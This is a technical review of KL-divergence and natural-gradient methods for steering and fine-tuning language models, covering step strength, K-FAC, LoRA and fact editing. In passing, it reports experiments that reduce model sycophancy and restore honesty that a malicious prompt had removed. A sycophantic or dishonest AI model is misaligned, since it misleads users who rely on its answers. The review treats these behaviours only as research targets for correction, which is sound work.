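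The prediction did well over all 3,515 measurements, which covered three objectives and three depths, although the measured advantage fell further below it as the interventions grew. The median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967. On logarithmic axes, the slope of measured against predicted advantage was 0.982 (95% interval 0.966 to 0.997), so a tenfold difference in predicted advantage corresponded to an almost tenfold difference in measured advantage. This is good evidence that G identifies both a better direction and the cases in which the correction is worthwhile.

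In another experiment, on 216 prompts and 16 models, Picozzi recomputed the natural-gradient and Euclidean directions after every step until the objective reached a target change of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 nats. The total KL divergence between successive predictions was 11 to 127 times smaller along the natural-gradient paths than along the Euclidean ones, depending on the model, objective and target.

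Picozzi limited the KL divergence of each step to 0.02 nats, which may have made the Euclidean paths take more steps. The summed KL divergence shrinks when a path has more steps, so the figures may understate the advantage over Euclidean paths.

These ratios are much larger than FishBack's, but they describe smaller changes. The objective is the log-odds of one continuation over another, so a change of 0.4 nats raises the relative probability of the preferred continuation only from 50% to 60%, while Wang and colleagues went up to 90%. Picozzi also counted the whole KL divergence between successive predictions, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only changes among tokens outside the verb pairs. The metric helps in both sets of results, but they don't give a common estimate of how much.

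Picozzi also steered two small instruction-tuned Qwen models. For the same average change in the objective, natural-gradient steering gave off-target divergence that was 8 to 74 times lower when reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 30 to 190 times lower when steering toward true statements about capital cities, and 4 to 550 times lower when steering writing style. Each method used the same step strength for all 12 prompts, so a few prompts with very high divergence could account for much of the difference in the averages.

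The method can combine objectives by taking a weighted sum of their covectors before solving for the direction. When Picozzi steered sycophancy and style together, changing the weights changed the balance between them. Adding two CAA vectors instead moved sycophancy the wrong way.

His results for depth partly agree with FishBack's. In Pythia-410M, as in the two 8-billion-parameter models, the advantage was largest at early and middle layers and shrank towards the output. But in GPT-2 Small, FishBack's advantage was most consistent at the deepest layer.

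### What a low KL divergence leaves out

For small enough steps, an exact natural-gradient step can't cause more KL divergence than a Euclidean step with the same effect on the score. This follows from the derivation, so Wang and colleagues argue that testing more concepts couldn't strengthen or weaken the claim. The experiments can show how large the benefit is and whether it remains with damping, approximation and long paths. Because they measure success by KL divergence, they can't show that it is the right thing to minimise.

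FishBack's off-target measure differs somewhat from what the method minimises, and as a result it misses the leakage of probability from the verb pairs to other tokens, which Park and colleagues found to be Euclidean steering's main fault. Wang and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the tokens outside the verb pairs to sum to one and compare only those. In the three-token example, "north" is the only such token, so its rescaled probability is always 1. The measure would therefore be zero for Euclidean steering, even though "north" becomes more than three times as likely.

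Wang and colleagues select contexts in which the verb pairs have at least 0.7 of the probability, although they justify the measure by writing that the pairs have only a small share. The measured part therefore has a weight of at most 0.3 in the off-target divergence that their theorem covers. The rest consists of shifts between different verbs and shifts between the verbs and everything else.

The concepts are also easier to define than most concepts people want to steer. Changing a verb ending or translating a word into French replaces one token with another, so we can list the tokens that should change and count the rest as off-target, but no such list exists for honesty or politeness. Picozzi's experiments extend to sycophancy and style, but he still defines each objective by comparing prewritten continuations.

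A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee good text either. Suppose steering moves 1% of every other token's probability to a nonsense token that the original model almost never predicts. The KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one is only 0.01 nats, but if this happens at every position, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing the nonsense token at least once. The divergence in the other direction is larger, at 0.13 nats if the token's original probability was one in a hundred million. The quadratic formula gives the same value for both directions.

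Good steering sometimes requires a high KL divergence. If we steer a model from English to French, nearly every later word should change. Minimising the disturbance makes sense for the part of the output that we want to keep, but we can't identify that part from the next-token distribution.

The main results of Park, Wang, Picozzi and their colleagues compare probability distributions, and each group evaluated its own method. A more direct test would have people or another model rate long steered answers for fluency, accuracy and expression of the intended concept. The groups used different models and implementations, so the lower KL divergence is less likely to come from a quirk of one experiment, but they all assume that staying close to the original prediction is desirable.

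Oozeer and colleagues tested their learned approximation of the metric by a different criterion, whether the predictions along a steering path resembled those the model makes on real prompts. At the end of the path, the intended answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as under the better of their two baselines, in all four tasks. The intermediate predictions were more natural for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. Because the metric was approximated, these failures aren't direct evidence against G, but they show that a method can reliably reach its target and still pass through unnatural predictions.

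## Setting steering strength by KL divergence

After choosing a direction v, we still have to decide how far to move along it. Steering usually adds αv to the hidden state at every token, with a single coefficient α found by trial and error. But the same coefficient can have very different effects on different prompts. In the three-token model, adding (0.65, 0) to the hidden state changes the prediction by 0.18 nats at (0, −0.752), where "east" and "west" are equally likely. At (2, −0.752), where "east" is already much more likely, the same step changes it by only 0.015 nats. We can instead set a limit on the KL divergence and let α vary, which keeps the size of the effect steady.

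### Differences between models and layers

The right coefficient also depends on the scale of a model's activations. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026) steered four small models towards medical, financial and legal text by raising the activations of sparse-autoencoder features. The average non-zero activation was about 1.8 in GPT-2 Small and 280 in Gemma-3-1B. A strength of 5 worked well in GPT-2 Small, but Gemma-3-1B still wrote a story about driving to a funeral when steered towards finance at that strength.

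They then set each model's strength in proportion to its average activation, using GPT-2 as the reference, and compared the result with a full search. They measured gains as increases in the text's similarity to the target domain.

| Model | Best strength found by search | Strength set by activation scale | Gain from search | Gain from scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5 | 5.0 | 0.241 | 0.224 |
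| Pythia-70M | 5 | 5.0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 30 | 17.6 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 500 | 792 | 0.239 | 0.232 |

Only the Gemma models test the rule, because the other two models got the same strength either way. GPT-2's gains differ even at the same strength, which suggests that differences of this size are noise. The rule set the strength 41% too low for one Gemma model and 58% too high for the other, yet the score barely dropped for either, so a wide range of strengths seems to work. However, the score mostly rewards domain vocabulary, and Joshi and colleagues report that steering made the text considerably less fluent.

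Setting one strength per model also fails to account for differences between layers. In GPT-2, a strength of 5 raised the medical score from 0.14 to between 0.31 and 0.38 at layers 5 to 9, but had no effect at layer 11.

### The strength that a limit allows

The predicted KL divergence of a step αv is ½ α² v^T G v. If we set this equal to a limit ε and solve for α, we get

α ≈ √( 2ε / (v^T G v) )

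For the three-token model with v = (1, 0) and a KL limit of 0.02 nats, the metric gives a maximum strength of 0.21 in the uncertain state and 0.65 in the confident one. The first value is almost exact. The second is less accurate because the metric changes over the longer step, and the exact maximums are 0.78 towards "east" and 0.56 towards "west".

The formula also explains why scaling steering strength by activation size can work. If one model's hidden states are t times as large as another's and nothing else differs, G is smaller by a factor of t² and the allowed strength is t times as large. Real models differ in other ways too, and scaling by activation size doesn't account for how the allowed strength varies with the steering direction and the prompt.

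We can use the formula by computing the single product Jv instead of the whole matrix G, because v^T G v is the variance of the logit changes that v causes.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, replace this variance with a worst-case bound. Let a be the Euclidean length of the logit change per unit of v. Because no eigenvalue of the Fisher metric on the logits exceeds ½, the KL divergence is at most ¼ α² a² when the logits change linearly, and the allowed strength is

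α = 2√ε / a

They also subtract a margin for the curvature of the layers above. In the three-token example, the bound gives 0.20 in both states, which is nearly right for the uncertain state but less than a third of the correct value for the confident one. The bound is much looser for a real vocabulary, because it gives changes to the logits of rare tokens as much weight as changes to those of likely tokens. Suppose v raises half of 100,000 logits by 0.1 and lowers the rest by 0.1, with half of the probability in each group. The KL divergence is about 0.005 nats, but the bound is 250 nats.

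Azizi and colleagues set a KL limit of 0.001 nats when steering three reasoning models towards shorter chains of thought on two mathematics benchmarks. The chains of thought became 34% to 67% shorter, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points. In one model, the chosen strength was close to the point where accuracy began to fall. The actual divergence was probably far below the bound, so this match doesn't show that 0.001 nats is the right limit. They used the median of *a* over 50 hidden states, so the guarantee doesn't cover states where *a* is larger than the median.

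### Measuring the divergence directly

We can also find the strength without a metric:

1. Run the model without steering and store its prediction.
2. Run it with each of several candidate strengths.
3. Compute the KL divergence from the unsteered prediction to each steered one.
4. Keep the largest strength whose divergence is within the limit.

The table shows this search in the three-token model.

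| Strength | KL in the uncertain state (nats) | KL in the confident state, towards "west" (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.070 | 0.009 |
| 0.8 | 0.265 | 0.048 |

With a KL limit of 0.02 nats, the search selects a steering strength of 0.2 in the uncertain state and 0.4 in the confident one. We can combine the search with the formula to avoid a coarse grid. In the confident state, the formula gives a strength of 0.65, but the actual KL divergence there is 0.029 nats. Multiplying 0.65 by √(0.02/0.029) gives 0.54, where the KL divergence is 0.019 nats.

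At the final layer, the divergence always grows with the strength because the log-normaliser is convex. At earlier layers it can rise and then fall, so a large candidate strength might pass even though a smaller one fails, which makes it safer to stop at the first failure.

The method developed from a rule that used KL divergence for a different purpose, to vary the steering strength from token to token. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) proposed that rule in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, where they steered the language, safety and formality of Mistral 7B. When they steered towards Italian only at the first token, the model wrote "Due", the Italian for "two", then continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". Steering at a strength of 4 at every token produced a jumble of Italian words.

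Their solution, Dynamic Activation Composition, repeats four steps for each new token:

1. Predict the token without steering and with a strength of 2.
2. Keep the most likely tokens that make up about 40% of the probability in either prediction, and rescale both predictions to those tokens.
3. Compute the KL divergence from the unsteered prediction to the steered one.
4. Use that number as the strength, up to a maximum of 2.

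Dynamic Activation Composition steers more when steering would change the prediction more, whereas a limit on KL divergence allows less steering in that case. Suppose a strength of 2 would cause a divergence of 0.5 nats at one token and 2 nats at another. Dynamic Activation Composition would use strengths of 0.5 and 2, while a limit of 0.1 nats would allow about 0.89 and 0.45 under the quadratic approximation. Scalena and colleagues treat a low divergence as a sign that the text already has the desired property and needs no more steering. In their experiments, which used only one model, the strength dropped sharply after the first few tokens, and the method usually gave the best balance between steering and fluency.

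In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) turned this mechanism into the threshold search described above. Their system steers agents that shop online or carry out household tasks in simulated environments. For each new task, it retrieves eight similar past tasks, computes a steering vector from the differences between successful and failed behaviour, and picks the largest candidate strength within the KL limit. Choosing the strength took 130 milliseconds, about twice as long as processing the prompt.

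The average score over four benchmarks rose from 22.6 to 28.9 for MiniCPM3-4B, from 28.1 to 31.4 for Qwen3-4B and from 30.6 to 36.3 for Qwen3-8B. CAA, which used one fixed vector per benchmark, lowered all three averages. These results don't show how much the KL limit contributed, because Zhao and colleagues also changed how they computed the vector. They report no measurable delay while the agent writes, so the search probably runs only once, before the first token. If so, later tokens could exceed the limit.

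Strength can also vary by token without any KL calculation. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a classifier to separate hidden states from honest and dishonest answers. Their methods move a hidden state only if it is on the dishonest side of the boundary, and one of them moves states more when they are farther from the boundary. In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, these methods and a fixed coefficient all restored much of the honesty that a malicious prompt had removed. The fixed coefficient reduced general capabilities the most and caused more repetition in long conversations. As in Dynamic Activation Composition, the strength depends on how much correction a token seems to need, so nothing limits how much steering changes the prediction.

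### What happens as the strength grows

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified model in which hidden states feed straight into the unembedding matrix. They assumed that each token belongs to exactly one concept and that the model has learned its training probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is the average hidden state for texts that express a concept minus the average for texts that don't.

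In this model, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token y by exp(α M(y)) and rescales the results to sum to one. M(y) is the token's average log-probability after the first set of texts minus its average after the second. The rate at which a token's log-probability changes with α is therefore

M(y) − M̄(α)

where M̄(α) is the average of M under the steered prediction. This average rises with α, as probability moves to tokens with higher M. Most tokens therefore gain probability until the average overtakes their own M, and then lose it again. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining. In the three-token model with v = (1, 0), M is 1 for "east", 0 for "north" and −1 for "west". This is why "north", in the earlier interpolation example, was most probable halfway between the states that favour "west" and "east".

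Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens of the target concept peak later than other tokens and that the concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve. They also prove that, for small α, the model's average loss rises by

½ α² × the average variance of M(y) over the training contexts

This is the quadratic KL formula again. M(y) is the change in a token's logit per unit of strength, apart from a shift shared by all tokens, so the variance of M(y) is v^T H v. In a perfectly trained model, the increase in loss exactly equals the average KL divergence from the unsteered prediction to the steered one.

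The final normalisation removes the length of the hidden state, so at very high strengths the prediction depends increasingly on v and less on the prompt. The loss then levels off.

These predictions were tested on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. The loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and flat at high strengths. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted. The concept's frequency in the output, as judged by another model, mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely next token. The claim that steering always raises the loss depends on assuming that the model is perfectly trained. In a real model, the loss can have a slope at zero strength, so a small step in one direction might lower it.

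They suggest choosing a strength by first finding the point where the output breaks down, then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most without raising the average loss over many texts beyond a set amount. Since the peaks occur at different strengths in different contexts, they also see a case for adapting the strength to each prompt.

### Spreading steering over the steps of a diffusion model

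A diffusion language model starts from masked or corrupted text and refines all positions together over many steps. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, asked how to divide the steering among these steps. For small strengths, the total KL divergence is approximately the sum of the costs ½ c_t α_t² at each step t, where

c_t = v^T G_t v

and G_t is the pullback metric at that step. If a unit of strength at step t raises the target score by s_t, the cheapest way to reach a given total is

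α_t ∝ s_t / c_t

For example, suppose that steering with a given strength causes the same KL divergence at each of two steps, but is five times as effective at the first. The best schedule steers five times as strongly there. A uniform schedule that reaches the same score causes 44% more KL divergence.

In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find when features for a topic, sentiment or style appear, and steered most in those periods. They didn't compute c_t, but their schedule approximates the best one if feature growth tracks s_t and the cost changes slowly. In a model called MDLM, topic features reached half their final growth after 2% of the steps, and sentiment features after 23%.

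The table compares this adaptive schedule with uniform steering, with results averaged over the three attributes. Confidence is a classifier's probability that the text has the target attribute.

| Model | Confidence, uniform | Confidence, adaptive | Fluency (1–5), unsteered | Fluency, uniform | Fluency, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
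| LLaDA | 95.0% | 84.8% | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| DREAM | 99.5% | 98.8% | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

In SEDD and LLaDA, some of the improvement in fluency probably comes from weaker steering. When Zhou and colleagues compared the schedules at equal confidence, the adaptive one still gave better text in 82% of comparisons. This is good evidence for timing the intervention, but the comparison doesn't test the pullback cost, which the schedule leaves out.

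### Choosing the limit

A KL limit also restricts the change we want. Grouping tokens can't increase the KL divergence, so raising a concept's next-token probability from 5% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 2.0 nats, in whichever direction we compute it. A limit of 0.02 nats can't raise the probability above about 11%. If we can list the tokens that should change, it makes more sense to limit the off-target KL.

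The order of the two predictions in the KL divergence matters for larger changes. In the previous section's Euclidean steering example, making "west" and "east" equally likely gave a KL divergence of 0.62 nats from the old prediction to the new one and 1.25 nats in the other order. A limit of 1 nat would therefore allow the change only when measured from old to new. Scalena et al. and Zhao et al. both measure from the unsteered prediction to the steered one, which barely penalises steering that gives a nonsense token a small probability.

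Small changes also add up over a text. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so at 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token answer could reach 4 nats. If the divergence is KL(steered ‖ original), 4 nats means that the steered model's answers are typically about 55 times more probable under that model than under the original. Keeping the whole answer within 0.02 nats would leave only 0.0001 nats per token and require a steering strength about 14 times smaller.

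Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this total in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. They optimise a separate steering vector u_t for the final hidden state at each position to increase a reward, and penalise the approximate cost ½ u_t^T H̄_t u_t, where H̄_t is the average of H over answers from the unsteered model. The penalty leaves out how steering one token affects the later text. They prove that this omission is negligible for small enough steps at a fixed answer length, but their error bound grows with the number of tokens. On preference and coding tasks, their method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task.

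A limit on KL divergence doesn't control which behaviour changes, either. In the three-token model's uncertain state, 0.02 nats is enough to raise "east" from 45% to 54% or "north" from 10% to 17%. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares steering directions at the same average KL divergence on neutral sentences, and cautions that equal divergence on those sentences doesn't necessarily mean equal disruption of a particular task. For example, a direction that ruined a model's arithmetic could still produce a low KL divergence on neutral sentences that contain no arithmetic.

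## Natural-gradient updates to weights

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes the weights, so it changes the hidden states for every later input. The pullback metric G still applies, because a layer's weights affect the prediction only through the layer's output.

### One layer and one example

Suppose a linear layer turns an input vector x into h = Mx. If we change the weight matrix M by ΔM, h changes by ΔM x. The KL divergence is then

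KL ≈ ½ (ΔM x)^T G (ΔM x)

where G is the pullback metric at h. Pehle and Slotine get the same expression by pulling the metric back to the space of weight matrices. For a pair of individual weights, M_ij and M_kl, the entry of the Fisher matrix is G_ik x_j x_l, so the whole matrix is

F = xx^T ⊗ G

The Kronecker product ⊗ replaces each entry of xx^T with that entry times the whole of G.

With a single example, the metric only constrains ΔM x, so the best update produces the same step δ in the hidden state as natural-gradient steering does. Many weight changes produce that step, and the smallest is

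ΔM = δ x^T / ‖x‖²

In the three-token model at (−2, −0.752), the natural-gradient step from "west" towards "east" was δ = (0.1, −0.048). If the layer's input is x = (1, 2), the weight change that produces this step has rows (0.02, 0.04) and (−0.0096, −0.0192). The weight change from ordinary gradient descent has the same first row but zeros in the second. It produces the Euclidean step (0.1, 0), which causes a larger KL divergence.

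Unlike steering, a weight update also changes the layer's output on other inputs. If the output changes by δ on input x, it changes by δ(x · x′)/‖x‖² on another input x′. For x = (1, 2), the output changes by 0.8δ on (2, 1) and doesn't change on (2, −1). We can't determine from a metric computed on one example whether the change on (2, 1) is harmful.

### Averaging over examples

To protect more than one prediction, we average xx^T ⊗ G over many examples. The resulting Fisher matrix is far too large to store. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has about 280 trillion entries.

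James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced a much smaller approximation in 2015, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). It averages the two factors separately:

F ≈ C ⊗ Ḡ

where C is the average of xx^T and Ḡ is the average of G. The two factors have 34 million entries in total. If Q is the gradient of the score with respect to M, the update is proportional to Ḡ^-1 Q C^-1, which requires inverting only the two small matrices.

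K-FAC averages xx^T and G separately, which is exact only if the entries of xx^T are uncorrelated with those of G. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, the log-odds between two tokens, so that G is p(1 − p). Half the examples have x = (1, 0) and p = 0.5, and the other half have x = (0, 1) and p = 0.99. In the exact average, the diagonal entry is 0.125 for the first weight and 0.005 for the second. K-FAC gives 0.065 for both, so it misses a 25-fold difference. In real models too, inputs that lead to confident predictions probably differ systematically from other inputs, though I don't know how large the resulting error is.

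K-FAC also treats each layer separately, although a change in one layer can reinforce or cancel a change in another. Within a layer, a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so treating positions as separate examples ignores how their effects combine.

For a single training example with covector q at the layer's output, Q is qx^T and the K-FAC update is proportional to

(Ḡ^-1 q)(C^-1 x)^T

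The first factor is a natural-gradient direction for the hidden state, and the second determines which inputs trigger it. Suppose most inputs have a large first coordinate, and C is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. The smallest weight change that produces the intended step at x = (1, 2) would also produce 60% of that step at a typical input such as (3, 0), whereas the update with C^-1 would produce only 7%.

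The choice of examples to average over also matters. Picozzi tested this by applying the same hidden-state change to many prompts. Like a weight update, such a change has to suit all of them. He learned the change from four prompts and measured the KL divergence it caused on continuations of four others. Averaging the metric over the test prompts gave 2.9 to 6.3 times less KL divergence than the Euclidean version, and at least 2.1 times less than averaging it over the prompts he learned from. The comparison somewhat favours the test-prompt average, because he used the same prompts to define that metric and to test it.

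### Ollivier's metrics on units

Ollivier had made a different compromise in 2013. He treated each unit of a network separately, where a unit is one coordinate of a hidden state. The weights leading into unit k get the matrix

F^(k) = average of G_kk xx^T

where G_kk is the k-th diagonal entry of G at the layer's output. This unitwise natural gradient keeps the exact average over examples, so it gets the costs of 0.125 and 0.005 right in the example above. But it ignores all interactions between units, which K-FAC keeps within a layer.

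Computing G_kk exactly takes one backward pass per network output, while Ollivier's backpropagated metric takes only one in total. It estimates a unit's sensitivity by adding up the sensitivities of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the square of the connecting weight, which ignores any cancellation between their effects. In the earlier two-layer example, a unit that raised h₁ and lowered h₂ by equal amounts would have an exact sensitivity of 0.09, but the backpropagated metric gives 1.08.

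Both metrics still need a full matrix for each unit. Ollivier's quasi-diagonal versions keep only the diagonal and the entries that link each weight to the unit's bias. When a weight changes, the update also adjusts the bias to keep the unit's average input roughly the same.

In the table, n is the number of units, d the number of connections into each unit, and m the number of outputs.

| Method | Cost per example, up to a constant | Changes that leave learning unaffected |
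|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | nd | – |
| Full natural gradient | n²d² + n²m | Any change of parameters |
| Unitwise natural gradient | nd² + ndm | Recoding each unit, or mixing the inputs to a unit linearly |
| Backpropagated metric | nd² | Same as unitwise |
| Quasi-diagonal natural gradient | ndm | Rescaling and shifting each unit |
| Quasi-diagonal backpropagated metric | nd | Rescaling and shifting each unit |

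For nonlinear changes, the invariance holds only in the limit of small steps. Damping also breaks it. In Ollivier's experiment, sigmoid and tanh versions of the same network diverged after about a dozen updates but ended up performing equally well.

The unitwise methods suit sparse networks with few outputs, but language models are dense and have many outputs. With 4,096 inputs per unit, the nd² computation is 4,096 times that of backpropagation. The methods' invariance is also unsuited to transformers, because rotating the residual stream mixes its units and changes the update. K-FAC without damping is unaffected by such rotations.

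In Ollivier's small compression task, the quasi-diagonal methods had a loss of 1.5 to 3.5 bits per example, compared with 25 to 36 for backpropagation. When he removed the few entries linking weights to biases from the quasi-diagonal backpropagated metric, the loss was about 12 bits with sigmoid units and 3.5 with tanh units. Those entries therefore accounted for much of the benefit with sigmoid units but little of it with tanh units.

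He also tested a common shortcut. Estimating the Fisher matrix F requires gradients for outputs sampled from the model's prediction. Many implementations use the correct output from the training data instead, which saves a backward pass but no longer estimates F. In the unitwise version, this shortcut left a loss of 25 to 28 bits, compared with 0.3 to 1.5 bits for the exact matrix.

### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

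Picozzi used the natural gradient for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that freezes the matrix M and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and rank 16, this leaves 32,768 numbers to train instead of about a million. Their Fisher matrix is

F = Σ_x J_x^T H_x J_x

where J_x now contains the derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the adapter's numbers. Picozzi solves for the update with matrix-free products, processing the examples in small groups to save memory.

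Different LoRA matrices A and B can give the same model. For example, multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the model unchanged, but the Adam optimiser then changes the product BA differently. The undamped natural gradient makes the same change to BA in both versions, to first order.

On Pythia-410M with rank-16 adapters, Picozzi found that the natural gradient caused 60 to 250 times less off-target change than Adam for the same gain on the target. On Pythia-70M with rank-4 adapters, he compared it with a stronger baseline, AdamW (a variant of Adam) with an explicit KL penalty and tuned settings. Across three levels of training gain and eight random seeds, that baseline caused only 1.57 times as much KL divergence as the natural gradient on 16 held-out prompts (95% interval 1.14 to 1.98).

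The second comparison is the better test of the metric. Plain Adam does nothing to limit off-target changes, so the first comparison partly measures the benefit of limiting them at all. But the model and the adapter rank also differ between the two experiments, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the penalty. Picozzi also measured task transfer and capability retention, but those results didn't support any claim broader than lower KL divergence on the held-out prompts.

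### A metric or a KL penalty

A KL penalty and a natural-gradient step solve almost the same problem when the update is small. Let g be the gradient of the training loss and Δθ the change in the weights. With a penalty of strength β, we minimise approximately

g · Δθ + (β/2) Δθ^T F Δθ

and the minimum is at Δθ = −(1/β) F^-1 g, which is the natural-gradient step. If both methods protect the same prompts and AdamW minimises the penalised loss fully, they should end up in nearly the same place.

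In practice AdamW may not get that far. The penalty's gradient is zero before training, so the penalty has no effect on the first step, and later steps have to correct the damage. That correction can be slow if F has very unequal eigenvalues. I suspect this accounts for most of the remaining 1.57-fold difference.

The penalty has an advantage in longer training because it measures the distance from the original model, while a natural-gradient step only limits the change from the current model. If 100 steps in the same direction each cause a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats, the quadratic formula gives 1 nat for the whole change, since the divergence grows with the square of the distance.

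The penalty also takes less compute. It needs the original model's predictions on the protected prompts, which we can store. At a damping of 1%, a natural-gradient update takes up to 85 products with F, and each product involves every example. Picozzi matched the methods by their gain on the training examples, so we can't tell from this comparison which is better for a given amount of compute.

### Using both in larger models

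Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, combined a Fisher–Rao penalty with K-FAC in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their method, GeoSD, trains a model without a worked solution to match the predictions it makes when given one. The loss is the squared Hellinger distance between the two predictions. The penalty, on the squared Fisher–Rao distance from a recent checkpoint, limits drift, and they refresh the checkpoint regularly so the model can keep learning.

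Close to the checkpoint, the gradient of the penalty is proportional to F(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ is the checkpoint's weights. Multiplying by F^-1 removes the factor of F, so the penalty moves the weights straight back towards θ₀ and avoids the slow correction that AdamW faces. K-FAC only approximates F, and Jukić and Titov estimate that approximation from the existing backward pass, so it may be closer to Ollivier's shortcut than to the true Fisher matrix.

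They trained on competition mathematics and tested on held-out problems from the same dataset and on four other mathematics benchmarks. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. "KL imitation" uses KL divergence as the loss, without the penalty or K-FAC, and "best rival" is the existing method that did best on the other benchmarks.

| Model | Test | Before training | KL imitation | Best rival | GeoSD |
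|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Same dataset | 61.4 | 84.1 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other benchmarks | 51.9 | 43.8 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Same dataset | 53.3 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Other benchmarks | 47.2 | 42.6 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Same dataset | 49.6 | 70.1 | 66.0 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Other benchmarks | 43.7 | 37.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 |

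These are large gains on the other benchmarks, with only 10% more training time and 21% more memory. But GeoSD changes the loss, the penalty and the optimiser together, so the table doesn't show how much K-FAC contributed. Jukić and Titov report that the new loss slowed the drift from the original model without stopping it, and that adding the penalty kept it under control. This fits the argument that limiting individual steps isn't enough.

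### Editing single facts

Picozzi also used the metric to edit individual facts from the CounterFact dataset. These edits are closer to steering than to fine-tuning, because he stores a change to the hidden state and leaves the weights unchanged. He uses a rule to decide whether to apply the change to a given prompt. Writing the change into the weights would remove the need for a rule, but the edit would then also affect other inputs, as in the single-example case above.

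For each of 30 facts in GPT-2, Picozzi computed one weight change with the metric and one without it (the Euclidean change). He scaled both to raise the log-odds of the new answer over the old one by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 150. The Euclidean change caused more KL divergence on the other tokens in all 30 cases, by a factor of 10.57 on average (95% interval 8.52 to 13.37). Because both changes raised the log-odds by the same amount, the difference in divergence comes from their directions.

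The metric's advantage also depended on the baseline here. In a separate test with 100 edits on GPT-2-XL, Picozzi raised the new answer's probability to 50% and measured the KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The median was 0.87 nats with the metric. Two versions without it had medians of 3.70 nats (4.2 times as high) and 1.22 nats (1.4 times as high).

On a standard editing benchmark with GPT-2-XL, Picozzi's system scored 100 out of 100, while ROME, a well-known method that edits weights, scored 85.8. This gap is weak evidence about the metric, because the system uses a rule that looks for the subject's name in the prompt, which switches the edit on for nearly every paraphrase and off for nearly every question about something else. The rule recognised only 32% of the subjects' alternative names. A trained classifier recognised 99.3% of them but lowered the overall score from 92.5 to 89.0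 in that comparison.

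## One global whitened inner product as the alternative

The pullback metric changes from one hidden state to the next, so researchers have to recompute it for each one. An older proposal, the causal inner product, uses one fixed inner product for every final hidden state. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) derived it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* from how concepts relate to one another, not from KL divergence.

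### Concepts that vary freely

A concept here is any property of the next word that can change on its own, such as its language or whether it refers to a man or a woman. Pairs of words that differ only in that property, such as "king" and "queen", define the concept. The main assumption is that the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors points in the same direction, g, for every pair. Since (w_queen − w_king) · z is the log-odds of "queen" over "king", g is a covector that measures the concept.

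Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. English→French and male→female are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English→French and English→Russian are not separable.

Park, Choe and Veitch look for an inner product on unembedding differences under which separable concepts are orthogonal. In coordinates, this means finding a matrix N such that

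g₁^T N g₂ = 0

for every separable pair. The vector Ng₁ is then a useful movement of z. It raises the log-odds of the first concept and leaves those of the second unchanged, because g₂ · (Ng₁) = 0. The same matrix therefore turns a probe for a concept into a steering vector. They prove that no other direction has this property if enough separable concepts exist to span the space.

Finding N from a list of concepts would take thousands of them, so they add an assumption about the vocabulary. If we draw a token uniformly at random and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, w · (Ng₁) and w · (Ng₂) are uncorrelated over the vocabulary. Let C be the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with every token counted once. The assumption then says that

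g₁^T N C N g₂ = 0

whenever g₁^T N g₂ = 0, and N = C^-1 satisfies this. The inner product of two unembedding differences u and v is therefore u^T C^-1 v. The matching inner product of two movements of z, δ and δ′, is δ^T C δ′. It is a whitened inner product because it becomes Euclidean in coordinates where the unembedding vectors have equal variance in every direction.

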